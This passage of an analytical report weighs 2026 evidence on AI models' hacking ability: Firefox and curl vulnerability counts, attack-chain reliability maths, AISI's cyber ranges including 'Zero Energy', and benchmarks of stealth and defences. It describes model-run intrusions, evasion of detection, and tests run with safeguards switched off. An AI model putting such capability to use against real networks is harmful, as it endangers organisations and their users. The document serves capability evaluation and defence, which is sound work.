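| Working exploits, protections removed | 2 in several hundred attempts | 181 in 250 attempts |

The last row is good evidence that exploitation improved, because both models worked on flaws from the same version of Firefox under similar conditions. Gary Marcus correctly objected that the testers had removed a main protection, but they removed it for both models. In the browser people use, which has that protection, Opus 4.6's success rate would be about zero and Mythos Preview's far below 72%, if the ExploitGym results are any guide. Mozilla had also already fixed the flaws with the next release, Firefox 148.

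The first row is harder to interpret because the increase from 22 to 271 reflects a new harness and a much larger effort as well as a new model. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025, and it credits both more capable models and much better ways of using them. After the first reports from Anthropic, Mozilla built its own harness, ran it on many machines at once, and connected it to its system for sorting and fixing bugs. More than 100 people contributed code. The same harness had already found an "impressive amount" of unknown flaws with Opus 4.6.

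The two figures may count different things. Anthropic's 22 are CVEs, which are separate entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, while Mozilla's 271 are individual bugs. Mozilla groups internally reported bugs under shared CVEs, so three CVEs covered 316 such bugs in Firefox 150.

The 180 high-severity bugs may not all give an attacker a way into Firefox, because Mozilla usually assigns that rating based on the kind of crash a bug causes. It doesn't build an exploit to check, but assumes that someone could exploit the bug with enough effort. Some of the bugs were in the sandbox, but those were reported on the assumption that the attacker had already taken over the part of the browser inside it. Mozilla's logs also contain many attempts to escape the sandbox by a route that human researchers had used before. An earlier change to Firefox's design stopped these attempts.

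The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* quotes Mozilla as saying it had seen no bug that "an elite human researcher" couldn't have found. The practical effect could still be large, because no team of such researchers had found 271 bugs in time for one release.

Other tests show that models can sometimes get through a finished product's defences. In OpenAI's test, GPT-6 Astra eventually broke into the official release of a browser. In one of Irregular's early tests on a physical phone, a model combined several flaws in a new way and reached private information. These are single successes, so they don't show how often such attacks work.

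### Project Glasswing

Mozilla was one of about 50 partners in Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave them early access to Mythos Preview to secure important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 22 May, after about six weeks, the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more participants in June.

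The Hacker News (2026) reports that 6,202 of these vulnerabilities were in more than 1,000 open-source projects. But the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, says that by 22 May Anthropic had passed on only 1,596 findings to 281 projects, and 97 had a confirmed fix. Maintainers need time to check reports and write repairs, so the low number of fixes doesn't show that the other findings were wrong. Anthropic says that verifying, disclosing and patching vulnerabilities now limit progress more than finding them does. Still, maintainers had had a chance to confirm far fewer than the 10,000.

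Public records are a better check. Epoch AI counted the high and critical vulnerabilities that 21 notable organisations recorded each month. The count was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. Epoch AI expected further growth because a flaw can take a while to appear in the records after someone finds it.

The timing fits the release of Mythos Preview, but the organisations also started searching much harder. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for using its models, and OpenAI had its own programme, Daybreak. The same effort with an older model would also have found more flaws, though how many more depends on how quickly the returns diminish. If the number of flaws found grew in proportion to spending, 3.6 times the budget would explain the whole increase in May, but if it grew only with the square root of spending, that would take about 13 times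 the budget. Nobody can tell how much of the rise is due to the model without knowing what the organisations spent before April.

Some partners thought the model itself was better. Amazon's cloud business told Anthropic that Mythos Preview outperformed earlier models and suggested improvements even to some of its best-tested code. Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks found that it could combine several minor flaws into a serious exploit, which would matter a lot for products with layered protections. But these are impressions from companies with early access, and Palo Alto Networks was also describing OpenAI's models.

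### The curl audit

Mythos Preview's results on curl were much less impressive. Stenberg, curl's lead developer, was offered access to the model, but after weeks of delay someone else ran the scan for him. The resulting report covered 178,000 lines of code and listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, according to his *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026). The curl team confirmed only one as a vulnerability and rated it low severity. Epoch AI describes the other four as false positives, but Stenberg counts three false positives and one that was "just a bug". The report also described about twenty ordinary bugs, nearly all of them real.

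Stenberg called the hype around Mythos Preview "primarily marketing" and saw no evidence that it was notably better at finding flaws than earlier AI tools. But he thought all of these tools were much better than traditional code analysers. He also acknowledged that Mythos Preview might do better on other software.

Later figures for curl are less reassuring. AISLE (2026) reports that Stenberg's post set off a wave of research and that curl's June release listed 18 vulnerabilities, then a record, six of them found by AISLE's own system. According to Stenberg's *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026), the October release fixed 22, including one of high severity. The project had published only two other high-severity vulnerabilities since 2021.

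An Anthropic researcher found the high-severity flaw with the company's new OSS Scanner, a service that scans important open-source projects. In *A UAF turned RCE* (2026), Stenberg calls the flaw one of curl's worst vulnerabilities in a long time, but thinks a successful attack outside the laboratory is very unlikely because so many conditions would have to be met at once. If the flaw was already in the code in May, the Mythos Preview scan missed it.

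The find persuaded Stenberg to enrol curl in the service, as his weekly letter of 14 November explains. The first batch from the scanner claimed 45 vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the team's initial verdicts, which the table sets beside those from May:

| Scan of curl | Claimed vulnerabilities | Confirmed | Ordinary bugs | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, May 2026 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
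| OSS Scanner, November 2026 | 45 | 5 | 36 | 4 |

All six confirmed flaws were of low severity. In November, 91% of the claims pointed to a real problem, but the curl team considered only 11% to be vulnerabilities. The scanner was evidently good at finding faulty code but poor at identifying which faults an attacker could exploit. Benchmarks that count a crash as success don't test this second ability. The two rows aren't strictly comparable, because the team had raised its standard for calling something a vulnerability, and Stenberg doesn't know which model the scanner uses.

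One of the four worthless claims was backwards, and following its advice would have introduced the flaw it described. Many of the ordinary bugs were ones no user had ever run into, and Stenberg is considering leaving the programme if the findings stay so trivial. In *ignore the slop* (2026), however, he calls AI reports in general "typically accurate and correct", though much too wordy. The project now gets so many that it handles all but the most serious in public so that others can help, according to *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026).

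### Separating the model from the money

The curl audit and the Glasswing totals can both be right because they measure different things. Before May, AISLE's system, ZeroPath and OpenAI's Codex Security had already searched curl and prompted 200 to 300 fixes in less than a year, including probably a dozen or more published vulnerabilities. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, older tools can find 80 of them, and a new model can find those 80 and another 10. The new model would find 90 flaws if nobody had searched the program with AI, but only 10 if people had already fixed the first 80. Its improvement over the older tools is 10 flaws in both cases, so the audit of a well-searched program comes closer to measuring that improvement.

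This can't be the whole explanation. If the earlier tools and Mythos Preview had found nearly everything in curl that AI can find, the records of June and October would not have followed within months. Newer models may have helped, and the number of people searching with different tools probably did too. One scan on an unknown budget is a small sample of what a model can find, which is a reason both to discount Stenberg's verdict on Mythos Preview and to take the spending explanation for Glasswing seriously.

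A fair test would give an old and a new model the same harness and the same budgets on the same frozen version of each product. Maintainers would then judge the findings without knowing which model had made them. The version has to stay frozen because otherwise the second model would search code from which the first had already removed the easy flaws. With invented numbers, the confirmed flaws might look like this:

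| | Budget of $10,000 | Budget of $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | 20 | 60 |
| Newer model | 30 | 90 |

Comparing the old model on the small budget with the new model on the large one gives a rise from 20 to 90, or 4.5 times. The table shows that the larger budget accounts for a factor of 3 and the newer model for a factor of 1.5. The budgets should be equal in dollars, not tokens, because a newer model may cost more per token, and attackers and defenders have to pay that cost.

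Cheng and colleagues used a design close to this one to test models on smart contracts. They chose 12 real exploits that became public after the models' training ended, and gave each model eight attempts to find and exploit the flaw in a simulation. Mythos Preview was the only model to succeed on all 12. It took $35 million in simulated funds, about 75% more than the next model. But a few valuable contracts can produce a gap like that, and the next model may have exploited almost as many contracts. The models were also told that every contract had a flaw, and the same number of attempts can cost more with one model than with another.

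Mozilla is well placed to compare models on a browser because its harness makes it trivial to swap one model for another. In April, it fixed roughly 310 bugs that the harness found with Mythos Preview and about 37 that it found with other models. Those counts aren't enough to compare the models' abilities, because they don't show how long each model searched.

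## Does success survive when an attack takes many steps?

Taking over a browser or a server is usually only one step of an intrusion. The attacker still has to explore the network, steal passwords, move to other machines and get the data out, and a mistake at any step can end the attack. A model could therefore be good at every step and still fail at nearly every complete attack.

### The arithmetic of long chains

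Suppose an attack has *n* steps, a model succeeds at each one with probability *p*, and the first failure ends the attack. If the steps are independent, the model's chance of completing the attack is *p*^*n*. At 95% per step, a 32-step attack would succeed about 19% of the time (0.95^32).

The chance of success rises sharply if the model can retry each failed step once. If the retry also has a 95% chance of working, a step fails both times only 0.25% of the time (0.05 × 0.05), and the whole attack succeeds about 92% of the time (0.9975^32). These retries add fewer than two extra tries on average. Restarting the entire attack is much less efficient, because two complete attempts would have only a 35% chance of at least one success, and the second could take as much work as the first.

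But a model can retry a failed step only if it detects the failure. The table gives the chance of completing 32 steps for models that detect none, half or all of their errors and retry once after each error they detect.

| Accuracy per step | Notices no errors | Notices half | Notices all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3% | 16% | 72% |
| 95% | 19% | 43% | 92% |
| 99% | 72% | 85% | over 99% |

A model that gets 90% of steps right and notices every error does as well as one that gets 99% right and notices none. For the 95% model, noticing every error helps as much as cutting its error rate to a twentieth. A benchmark of single tasks measures something close to the first column of this table, but provides little evidence of how often a model notices its errors.

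Real retries help less than these, because a model may repeat its mistake, and some mistakes (such as crashing the only machine that leads further into the network) can't be undone. But a real network often has more than one route to the same data, so a failed step doesn't necessarily end the attack.

### Research on long tasks

The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, proposed that an agent's risk of failure is constant for every minute a human would need for the task. The chance of success is then

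P = 2^(−t/h)

where *t* is the human time and *h* is the model's half-life (its 50% time horizon). This is the same as *p*^*n*, with time in place of steps. It implies that a model is 80% reliable only on tasks about a third as long as its half-life, and 99% reliable on tasks about a seventieth as long.

Ord used METR's data on software tasks, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) had published in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded half the time on tasks of 59 minutes and 80% of the time on tasks of 15 minutes. Ord's formula, which assumes that the risk of failure stays constant throughout a task, predicts 80% success at 19 minutes. In 2026 Ord discussed a reanalysis by Gus Hamilton in which the risk fell as a task went on. If that is right, models would succeed at long tasks more often than the formula predicts. However, a mixture of easy and hard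 tasks would produce the same pattern even if the risk on each task were constant, because the tasks that a model gets far into without failing are mostly the easy ones.

In METR's data, humans' success rate fell more slowly with task length than Ord's formula predicts. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier mistakes, which would put them further to the right in the table above.

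In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha and colleagues (2025) tested how well models carry out steps that require no planning or specialist knowledge. They gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word. At every turn, the model received some words, looked up their numbers and added them to a running total. If a model's accuracy per step is *p*, it has a probability *s* of completing ln(*s*)/ln(*p*) steps. For a 50% chance of success, this is about 14 steps at 95% accuracy, 69 at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. Seemingly small gains on a single-step test can therefore multiply the length of task a model can finish.

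The researchers also inserted wrong answers into the record of earlier turns and found that this made models more likely to get the next turn wrong. Larger models had the same problem. For such models, *p*^*n* overestimates the chance of success, because *p* falls after the first mistake. Models that reasoned before answering did not show this effect, and could complete far more steps in one turn. GPT-5 managed more than 1,000 and Claude 4 Sonnet 432.

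The strongest hacking agents all reason before acting, so they may largely avoid this problem. But reasoning doesn't erase every mistake. If an agent writes the wrong owner for a stolen password in its notes, or leaves a machine broken, the error will still be there 50 actions later.

Adding numbers is also an unusually tidy task. Kwa and colleagues scored their software tasks on 16 features that make work "messy", including mistakes that can't be reversed and surroundings that change while the agent is working. Each additional feature was associated with a drop of about eight percentage points in the success rate, relative to what the task's length alone would predict. The average task had only about three of these features, so the study provides little evidence about very messy work. However, success rates rose at similar speeds on the tidier and messier tasks, which gives some support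 for trusting trends in success rates more than their levels.

In a smaller METR study from August 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from large software projects. It passed the automatic tests on 38% of them, but none of its work was good enough to merge without changes. Many of the problems were missing documentation, thin test coverage or poor style. An intruder's code doesn't need to be documented, thoroughly tested or tidy, so these flaws would probably hinder an attack less than they hindered merging.

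### "The Last Ones" and "Cooling Tower"

AISI's range "The Last Ones" is the best-documented test of a long attack. It simulates a corporate network of roughly 20 machines in four sections, and *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* groups the attack's 32 steps into nine milestones. A run can use up to 100 million tokens, far more than fits in a context window, so the harness has to condense the record of earlier steps. Losing a detail this way could stop the attack much later.

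An early version of Mythos Preview, which AISI tested on this range in April, completed an average of 22 steps and finished the range in three of ten attempts. AISI later reported that a newer version finished it in six of ten.

In July 2026, Kimi K3 became the first open-weight model reported to finish the range, succeeding in one of ten attempts in a joint British and American assessment (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). It looks far behind the leading models of that month, which finished in six and seven of ten attempts, and this is the relevant comparison for how far open models lagged at the time. It looks closer to the early version of Mythos Preview, which finished in three of ten.

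These results also allow a rough test of whether models fail at a constant rate. If the risk of failure is the same at every step, the average number of steps completed implies a particular completion rate. But some steps take more work than others. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that later steps need longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge. AISI's original paper on its ranges estimated that an expert would need 14 hours in total, but only about six for the first 22 steps. AISI now puts the total at 20 hours. The table therefore also gives the completion rate implied by a constant risk per expert hour, which is Ord's version.

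| Model | Average steps | Implied completion rate, equal risk per step | Implied completion rate, equal risk per hour | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 22% | 11% | 0 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 25% | 14% | 1 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, early version | 22 | 46% | 34% | 3 of 10 |
| Leading US models, July 2026 | 28.5 | 80% | 73% | 13 of 20 |

(The last row assumes that the average of 28.5 steps and the six and seven completions concern the same two models.)

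The models completed 17 of the 50 attempts, compared with about 25 expected if the risk of failure were the same at every step and about 20 if it were the same in every hour, as in Ord's version. Ord's version is closer, but every model finished less often than it predicts, so the failures seem to cluster at the harder, later steps. Chance could also explain a difference this small, and some runs may have stopped because they ran out of tokens.

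More attempts or better error-checking will help a model that fails because of occasional slips, but not one that can't do a particular step. AISI reports that GLM-5.2, another open model, kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI adds that such curves don't show whether a model lacked the hacking skill for the step where it stalled or could not sustain a plan for that long. Running the model on that step alone, with all the earlier steps already completed, would help to tell the two apart.

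AISI's "Cooling Tower" range suggests that the number of steps in an attack is a poor guide to whether a model will complete it. The range simulates an attack on the control systems of an industrial plant and has only seven steps. The early Mythos Preview's results on "The Last Ones" imply a success rate of about 97.6% per step, so it should have completed all seven steps about 84% of the time, but it never did. It got stuck in the ordinary computer network before reaching the industrial equipment, so AISI could not conclude that it was bad at industrial systems in particular. The newer version completed the range in three of ten attempts.

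Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* builds the idea of a decisive hardest step into a formula. SOLVE+ rates how difficult an attack scenario would be for a human, usually on a scale from 0 to 10:

difficulty = *o*/5 + ln(Σ e^(*s*ᵢ) − (*n* − 1))

Here *s*ᵢ is the difficulty of step *i*, *n* is the number of steps, and *o* is the difficulty of planning and coordinating the whole operation. Ignoring *o*, 32 steps rated 3.0 each have a total difficulty of 6.4, so length matters when all the steps are alike. But adding 31 such steps to a single step rated 8.0 raises the total only to 8.2. The numbers come from Irregular's judgement, not from a measured law, and models may not find the same things hard as people do. Still, the formula describes what happened on "Cooling Tower" reasonably well, while *p*^*n* is badly wrong there.

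### Single tasks compared with whole attacks

If single tasks predicted whole attacks well, models that tie on the first should also tie on the second. AISI's results for open-weight models show that they sometimes don't:

| Open model | Performance on single tasks | Performance on "The Last Ones" |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | About the same as Opus 4.6 | About the same as Opus 4.5 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | About the same as Opus 4.5 | Below Sonnet 4.5 |

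GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 at all four difficulty levels of the single tasks, so a weakness on hard tasks doesn't explain the difference on the range. AISI found broadly similar results on its other ranges, though it did not tune its setup to get the most out of the open models.

Kimi K3 shows the opposite pattern. On ExploitBench, it failed to run code of its choice with any of the 41 flaws, whereas the leading models did so with 20 on average. Yet it completed a whole simulated intrusion, which the leading models did in only about two-thirds of their attempts. "The Last Ones" contains vulnerabilities that its designers planted, and getting through such a network evidently doesn't require writing a full browser exploit. A low score on one kind of test is therefore not good evidence of safety on the other, and a model that scores zero on the top step of an exploitation benchmark can still threaten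 a weakly defended company.

Ord's formula can also turn results on single tasks into a forecast for the range. With 50 million tokens per task, AISI's best models were 80% reliable on tasks of about 14 hours, which implies a success rate of 0.8^(20/14), or 73%, on a 20-hour attack. With only 2.5 million tokens, they were 80% reliable on two-hour tasks, which implies 0.8^(20/2), or 11%. The leading models actually completed 65% of their attempts. The forecast from the larger budget is close, though the 14-hour figure was probably an extrapolation. A forecast from the standard small-budget scores would have badly underestimated the models' success on the longer attack.

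Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* describes a private set of attack scenarios modelled on real incidents but built in new environments, so that a model can't recall a published solution. Some include simulated employees who may fall for a deception, and monitoring tools that respond to the attacker's actions. Irregular argues that models often do well on individual tasks but fail when they have to put them in order, choose between branches, or fix problems they caused themselves. It also says that tests of single tasks "underestimate operational risk" because they hide these failures. That seems backwards, since hiding failures would normally make a model look more dangerous than it is.

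Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that at the end of 2025, when the best Cybench score was 82%, every publicly evaluated model scored 0% on CyScenarioBench. At that point, critics of benchmarks were right that a high score on puzzles hardly predicted whether a model could complete an attack.

They did not stay right for long. GPT-5.3-Codex still completed no scenario from start to finish, even with up to 1,000 tool calls per run, as Irregular's *Model Evaluation* reports. GPT-5.4 completed some, though it got worse in long scenarios that required it to keep its reasoning consistent (Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.4-Thinking Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* doesn't give a number). GPT-5.5 solved more of them at a lower cost per success, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.5 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. Irregular's *Assessing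 GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* has the first detailed figures, which the table sets beside those for GPT-6 Astra:

| Model | Scenarios solved at least once | Average success, all scenarios | Average success, solved scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 of 11 | 28% | about 44% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 9 of 10 | 59% | about 66% |

The last column can be calculated from the other two if every scenario counts equally. Astra solved a larger share of the scenarios and solved those more reliably, although the two sets of scenarios were not quite identical. Within a year, models went from solving none of the scenarios to solving almost all of them at least once.

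Results on single tasks did little to predict the later part of this rise. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had both solved all 22 of Irregular's medium and hard single tasks, so the count of solved tasks could not rise further. Their average success rates were also nearly the same, at 100% and 98% on network tasks, 92% and 91% on finding and exploiting flaws, and only 54% and 56% on avoiding detection. If an attack needed one task of each kind and the tasks were independent, GPT-5.6 Sol would complete all three only about half the time (0.98 × 0.91 × 0.56), even though it had solved every task in the set.

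Better recovery from errors may explain much of Kimi K3's improvement over GLM-5.2. Irregular writes that Kimi K3 was better at keeping track of the state of an attack, reading the output of its tools correctly and recovering from failed approaches. GLM-5.2 often completed the early stages but never a whole scenario, as we would expect if it recovered from fewer errors. But Kimi K3 also scored higher at writing exploits (32% to 24% on ExploitBench), so its individual steps were probably better too. Irregular has not published how often either model noticed its own errors, though evaluators already have the logs to count this. It also says that its tools for measuring how errors build up are still coarse.

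### Operations that last weeks

"The Last Ones" takes an expert 20 hours, or half a working week. Irregular points out that a real operation can take an expert weeks or months, and no published benchmark lasts that long. If the risk of failure in each hour stayed constant, a model that completes a 20-hour attack 65% of the time would complete a 40-hour one 42% of the time and a 160-hour one, about a month's work, 3% of the time. The 3% figure could be much higher if the risk falls as an attack goes on. It could also be lower, because over a month passwords expire, administrators install updates, and machines the attacker controlled disappear. The ranges don't change in these ways during a run.

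Nobody has run such a test, partly because of the cost. AISI estimates that a model needs billions of tokens to do even a week of human work. Models also improve so quickly that a month-long test might be outdated before it was built. By December 2026, two models had already solved AISI's harder range, "Zero Energy", in every run they completed.

Benchmarks also give the model a specific goal, such as stealing data from a particular database in "The Last Ones" or finding a flag in other tests. Real attackers often start with vaguer goals, such as making money or learning what a government is planning, and decide along the way what is worth taking. Irregular's worked example for SOLVE+ imitates APT29, a group widely attributed to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The attackers first take whatever they can reach quickly, then judge whether the victim is valuable enough to justify a slower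 and quieter intrusion. A model could carry out both stages perfectly but misjudge the victim's value and spend weeks on a worthless network.

This kind of judgement is hard to score because no flag shows that a model chose a good target. Evaluators could hide several kinds of data in a range, give the model only a broad aim, and have experts rate what it took and what it ignored, without knowing which model they are rating. A human attacker could instead make these choices and leave the rest to the model. That would slow the attacker down, but a model could then be useful in a long operation without passing such a test.

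## Does success carry over to defended and live networks?

An agent that completes AISI's "The Last Ones" has got through a small, weakly defended network by a route that the designers put there. Nobody was watching, and alarms cost the agent nothing. A company's network usually differs from the older ranges in four ways:

- People or tools watch for intrusions and respond while they are under way, which is called active defence.
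- Raising an alarm has a cost, because it can get the intruder thrown out.
- The network is cluttered with unrelated machines, old software, forgotten accounts and people doing their jobs.
- Nobody has planted a way in, so there may not be one.

Most of these differences make a real attack harder. Clutter hides the useful machines among useless ones, but it can also help the attacker by leaving more mistakes to exploit. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that when models from four developers reached real systems during tests in the summer of 2026, most of them got in by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords.

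### Zero Energy

AISI's newest range, "Zero Energy", has no planted attack route. It simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. The network has separate corporate, management and research sections, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and software on each machine that blocks suspicious activity. The models started with a connection to the network but no login details. AISI told them only that their goal was to gain administrative control of the research section.

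AISI published the results on 1 December 2026. The times and costs come from Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*.

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |

An infrastructure fault ended GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run early. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, the source of the "five hours" in many headlines, took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Some coverage compared those five hours with the five months AISI had needed to build the range, but Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that building a test and passing it are different tasks.

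According to AISI, both Astra models did "original and experimental security research". They formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this in its ranges before. It is some evidence against the worry that models succeed only when someone has left them a puzzle to solve.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs on this range, which puts its true success rate there above 78% with 95% confidence. But all 12 runs attacked the same network, so they provide only one data point for estimating how many hardened networks the model could break into.

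That network also had a misconfigured router, which let the models reach protected internal services without first taking over an outward-facing machine. AISI therefore treats the runs as if the attacker already had a foothold. The error matters more for the claim that a model could break into a hardened company from outside than for the comparison with "The Last Ones", which also starts the agent inside the network. AISI plans to test starting inside and outside the network separately in the next version.

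The result is still informative despite the error, because real networks contain similar mistakes. Specialists designed Zero Energy to be secure and government experts reviewed it, but it still had an unintended flaw.

AISI lists several other limits:

- It tested the models with their cyber safeguards switched off, so the results don't show what a member of the public could do with them.
- The range had automated protection but no security team, human or AI, to respond to an intrusion.
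- Some of Windows' built-in protections were off because they didn't work well in the simulation.
- The software lacked updates from September 2026 onwards. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, dates GPT-6.2 Astra's runs to 10–13 November, so it was more than two months behind.
- The network was small, with no real users, no old clutter and no cloud services. AISI itself calls a network without cloud services "unusual today".

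The results may also understate what the models can do. The models had no internet access, and AISI thinks that a better harness, a larger budget or a human steering the agent could have helped. It calls the findings "a floor, not a ceiling", but this lower-bound view has the same weakness as before, because twelve successes on an unmonitored network don't establish a minimum level of success on a monitored one.

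AISI says the results support OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top level of its safety framework. One criterion for that rating is that a model can devise and carry out a new attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a high-level goal. AISI considers results from a network that nobody was defending at the time enough to show this. A target can be hardened without anyone watching it, because the term describes how the system was set up.

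### How the NCSC read the result

The NCSC published its own interpretation of the result the same day in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. As quoted in KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, the NCSC did not consider the result "proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation today". But the agency thought it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some British company networks, particularly those that fall short of the government's basic security standards.

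This inference goes beyond what AISI tested, because Zero Energy was much better protected than the networks that the NCSC is most worried about. It is still reasonable, because a model that gets through strong controls should usually get through weak ones, although a large, messy network takes longer to explore.

The NCSC also expects open-weight models, which attackers can run without safeguards, to reach a comparable level during 2027. If they do, AISI's decision to switch off the safeguards seems less artificial, and its test roughly shows the capabilities many attackers could have within a year or so.

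The most disputable part of the NCSC's reading is that such attacks would probably be detectable. Even if they are, somebody has to notice and act. The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026) covers a report by CISA, the US cyber defence agency, on two exercises in which its own staff attacked critical infrastructure organisations that had agreed to it. The attackers gained domain-wide control in both. One organisation's security team detected and contained the initial intrusion, but the other organisation detected nothing. The attackers in both cases were people, and a noisier AI agent might have been easier to spot.

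### Firewalls, decoys and simulated defenders

Some benchmarks include defences in the test. An early one, *PACEbench* (2025), has tasks in which a web application firewall, a filter that blocks suspicious requests, stands between the agent and a vulnerable program. None of the seven models tested got past a firewall. Those models are now more than a year old. A firewall is also a limited defence, because it blocks requests automatically but doesn't investigate them or lock the attacker out of the rest of the network.

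*AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, June 2026) describes two sets of tasks. The first has 110 vulnerabilities in 15 real web applications, which the agent has to find and exploit from outside. Of these, 18 were not publicly known, 56 had been published and 36 were added by the researchers. The second set has eight simulated company networks with 156 machines, of which only 43 are on a route an attacker can use to advance. The rest are decoys, which makes this one of the few tests with many irrelevant machines.

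The table gives the average success rate over three attempts, when the agent received only an address to start from.

| Model and harness | Web applications | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 with Codex | 16.1% | 31.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code | 14.5% | 15.0% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max with Qwen Code | 12.4% | 13.0% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro with Claude Code | 8.2% | 12.2% |
| GLM-5.1 with Claude Code | 8.2% | 11.4% |
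| Kimi 2.6 with Kimi Code | 3.0% | 5.7% |

The order is the same in both columns, as people who trust rankings would predict. The gaps are not. GPT-5.5 was barely ahead of Opus 4.7 on web applications but twice as successful in the networks. (Opus 4.7 refused to continue in 12 attempts, which the researchers left out.)

The agents' main difficulty on the web applications was finding the flaws. When Liu and colleagues told the agents which pages were vulnerable, success rose by up to 22 percentage points. Also telling them the type of flaw added much less. GPT-5.5 detected 35% of the flaws that took two interactions to reach and 11% of those that took six. Benchmarks that tell agents where the flaw is therefore remove the main difficulty these agents faced.

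A map of the machines in the networks helped several agents only a little. They wasted effort on machines with nothing to exploit, and after taking over a useful one, they often failed to search it for information that would get them further into the network. More concrete hints about the weaknesses raised GPT-5.5's score to 46.3%.

Some of the networks also have limited defences, including antivirus software, fake services called honeypots that exist only to expose intruders, and machines that restart during the test, so the attacking agent has to regain access. In some networks, another AI agent acts as a defender and reacts to suspicious behaviour such as repeated failed logins.

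The agents were better at coping with automatic defences than at staying unnoticed. When antivirus software removed one of their tools, they could adapt it and quickly regain access. But they repeatedly triggered honeypots and left warnings in the logs. Liu and colleagues conclude that acting stealthily "remains an important open challenge". The scores don't reflect this, because the researchers counted the machines an agent took over and deducted nothing for the alarms it raised.

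AgentCyberRange's low scores are better evidence about *which* parts of an attack are hard than about how often today's models would succeed. The 31.7% therefore doesn't show that realistic networks are still mostly safe from AI. The benchmark stops each attempt after two hours. Under that limit, GPT-6.2 Astra would have scored zero on Zero Energy, where its fastest run took more than five hours. The models in the table are also older than Astra.

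Irregular's results support the point about stealth. On its single tasks, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every attempt at attacking networks and exploiting flaws, while GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 94% and 85% of attempts, respectively. On avoiding detection, Astra scored 52% and Sol 51%. Irregular's earlier comparison of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which gave slightly different figures for Sol, also showed little progress on avoiding detection. These models have evidently become better at hacking without becoming much better at hiding. A benchmark that ignores alarms would show only the improvement in hacking.

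### Trials on networks with permission

A simulation contains only what its designers thought to include. The alternative is to test an agent on a real network with the owner's permission.

In the best-known trial, Justin Lin, Eliot Jones, Donovan Jasper and colleagues had ten security professionals, six existing AI agents and their own agent, ARTEMIS, look for vulnerabilities in a large university's network of about 8,000 machines. They published the results in December 2025 in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*.

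ARTEMIS came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. It reported nine valid vulnerabilities, and its 82% validity rate implies about two invalid reports. Existing agents such as Codex did worse than most of the humans, so the harness seems to have mattered a great deal. One version of ARTEMIS cost $18 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional. But the AI agents raised more false alarms than the humans and struggled with tasks requiring a graphical interface.

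The trial is good evidence that agents could already find real flaws in a cluttered network in 2025, when no publicly evaluated model could complete a scenario on CyScenarioBench. The two results are compatible because the trial's participants could report any flaw they found among thousands of machines, while CyScenarioBench requires an agent to reach a particular goal.

The trial used a real network but didn't test active defence, because the university's IT staff knew about the test and let through actions they would normally have stopped. The sample was also small, with ten people and a few agents on one network.

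AISI carried out a similar exercise on its own systems in 2026. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week search of the cloud platform on which its researchers work. The target was a staging copy, which has the same setup and defences as the platform in daily use but no real data. The agent began with the access of an ordinary researcher and tried to reach information that such a person shouldn't see. The teams compared three methods:

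| Method | Human effort to start | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A coding agent reviews the source code | Lowest | Most reports rated high or critical, but also the most noise |
| An agent works in the environment by itself | Medium | Found a serious flaw that nobody had noticed |
| A security researcher directs the agent and approves each action | Highest | Found the same flaw |

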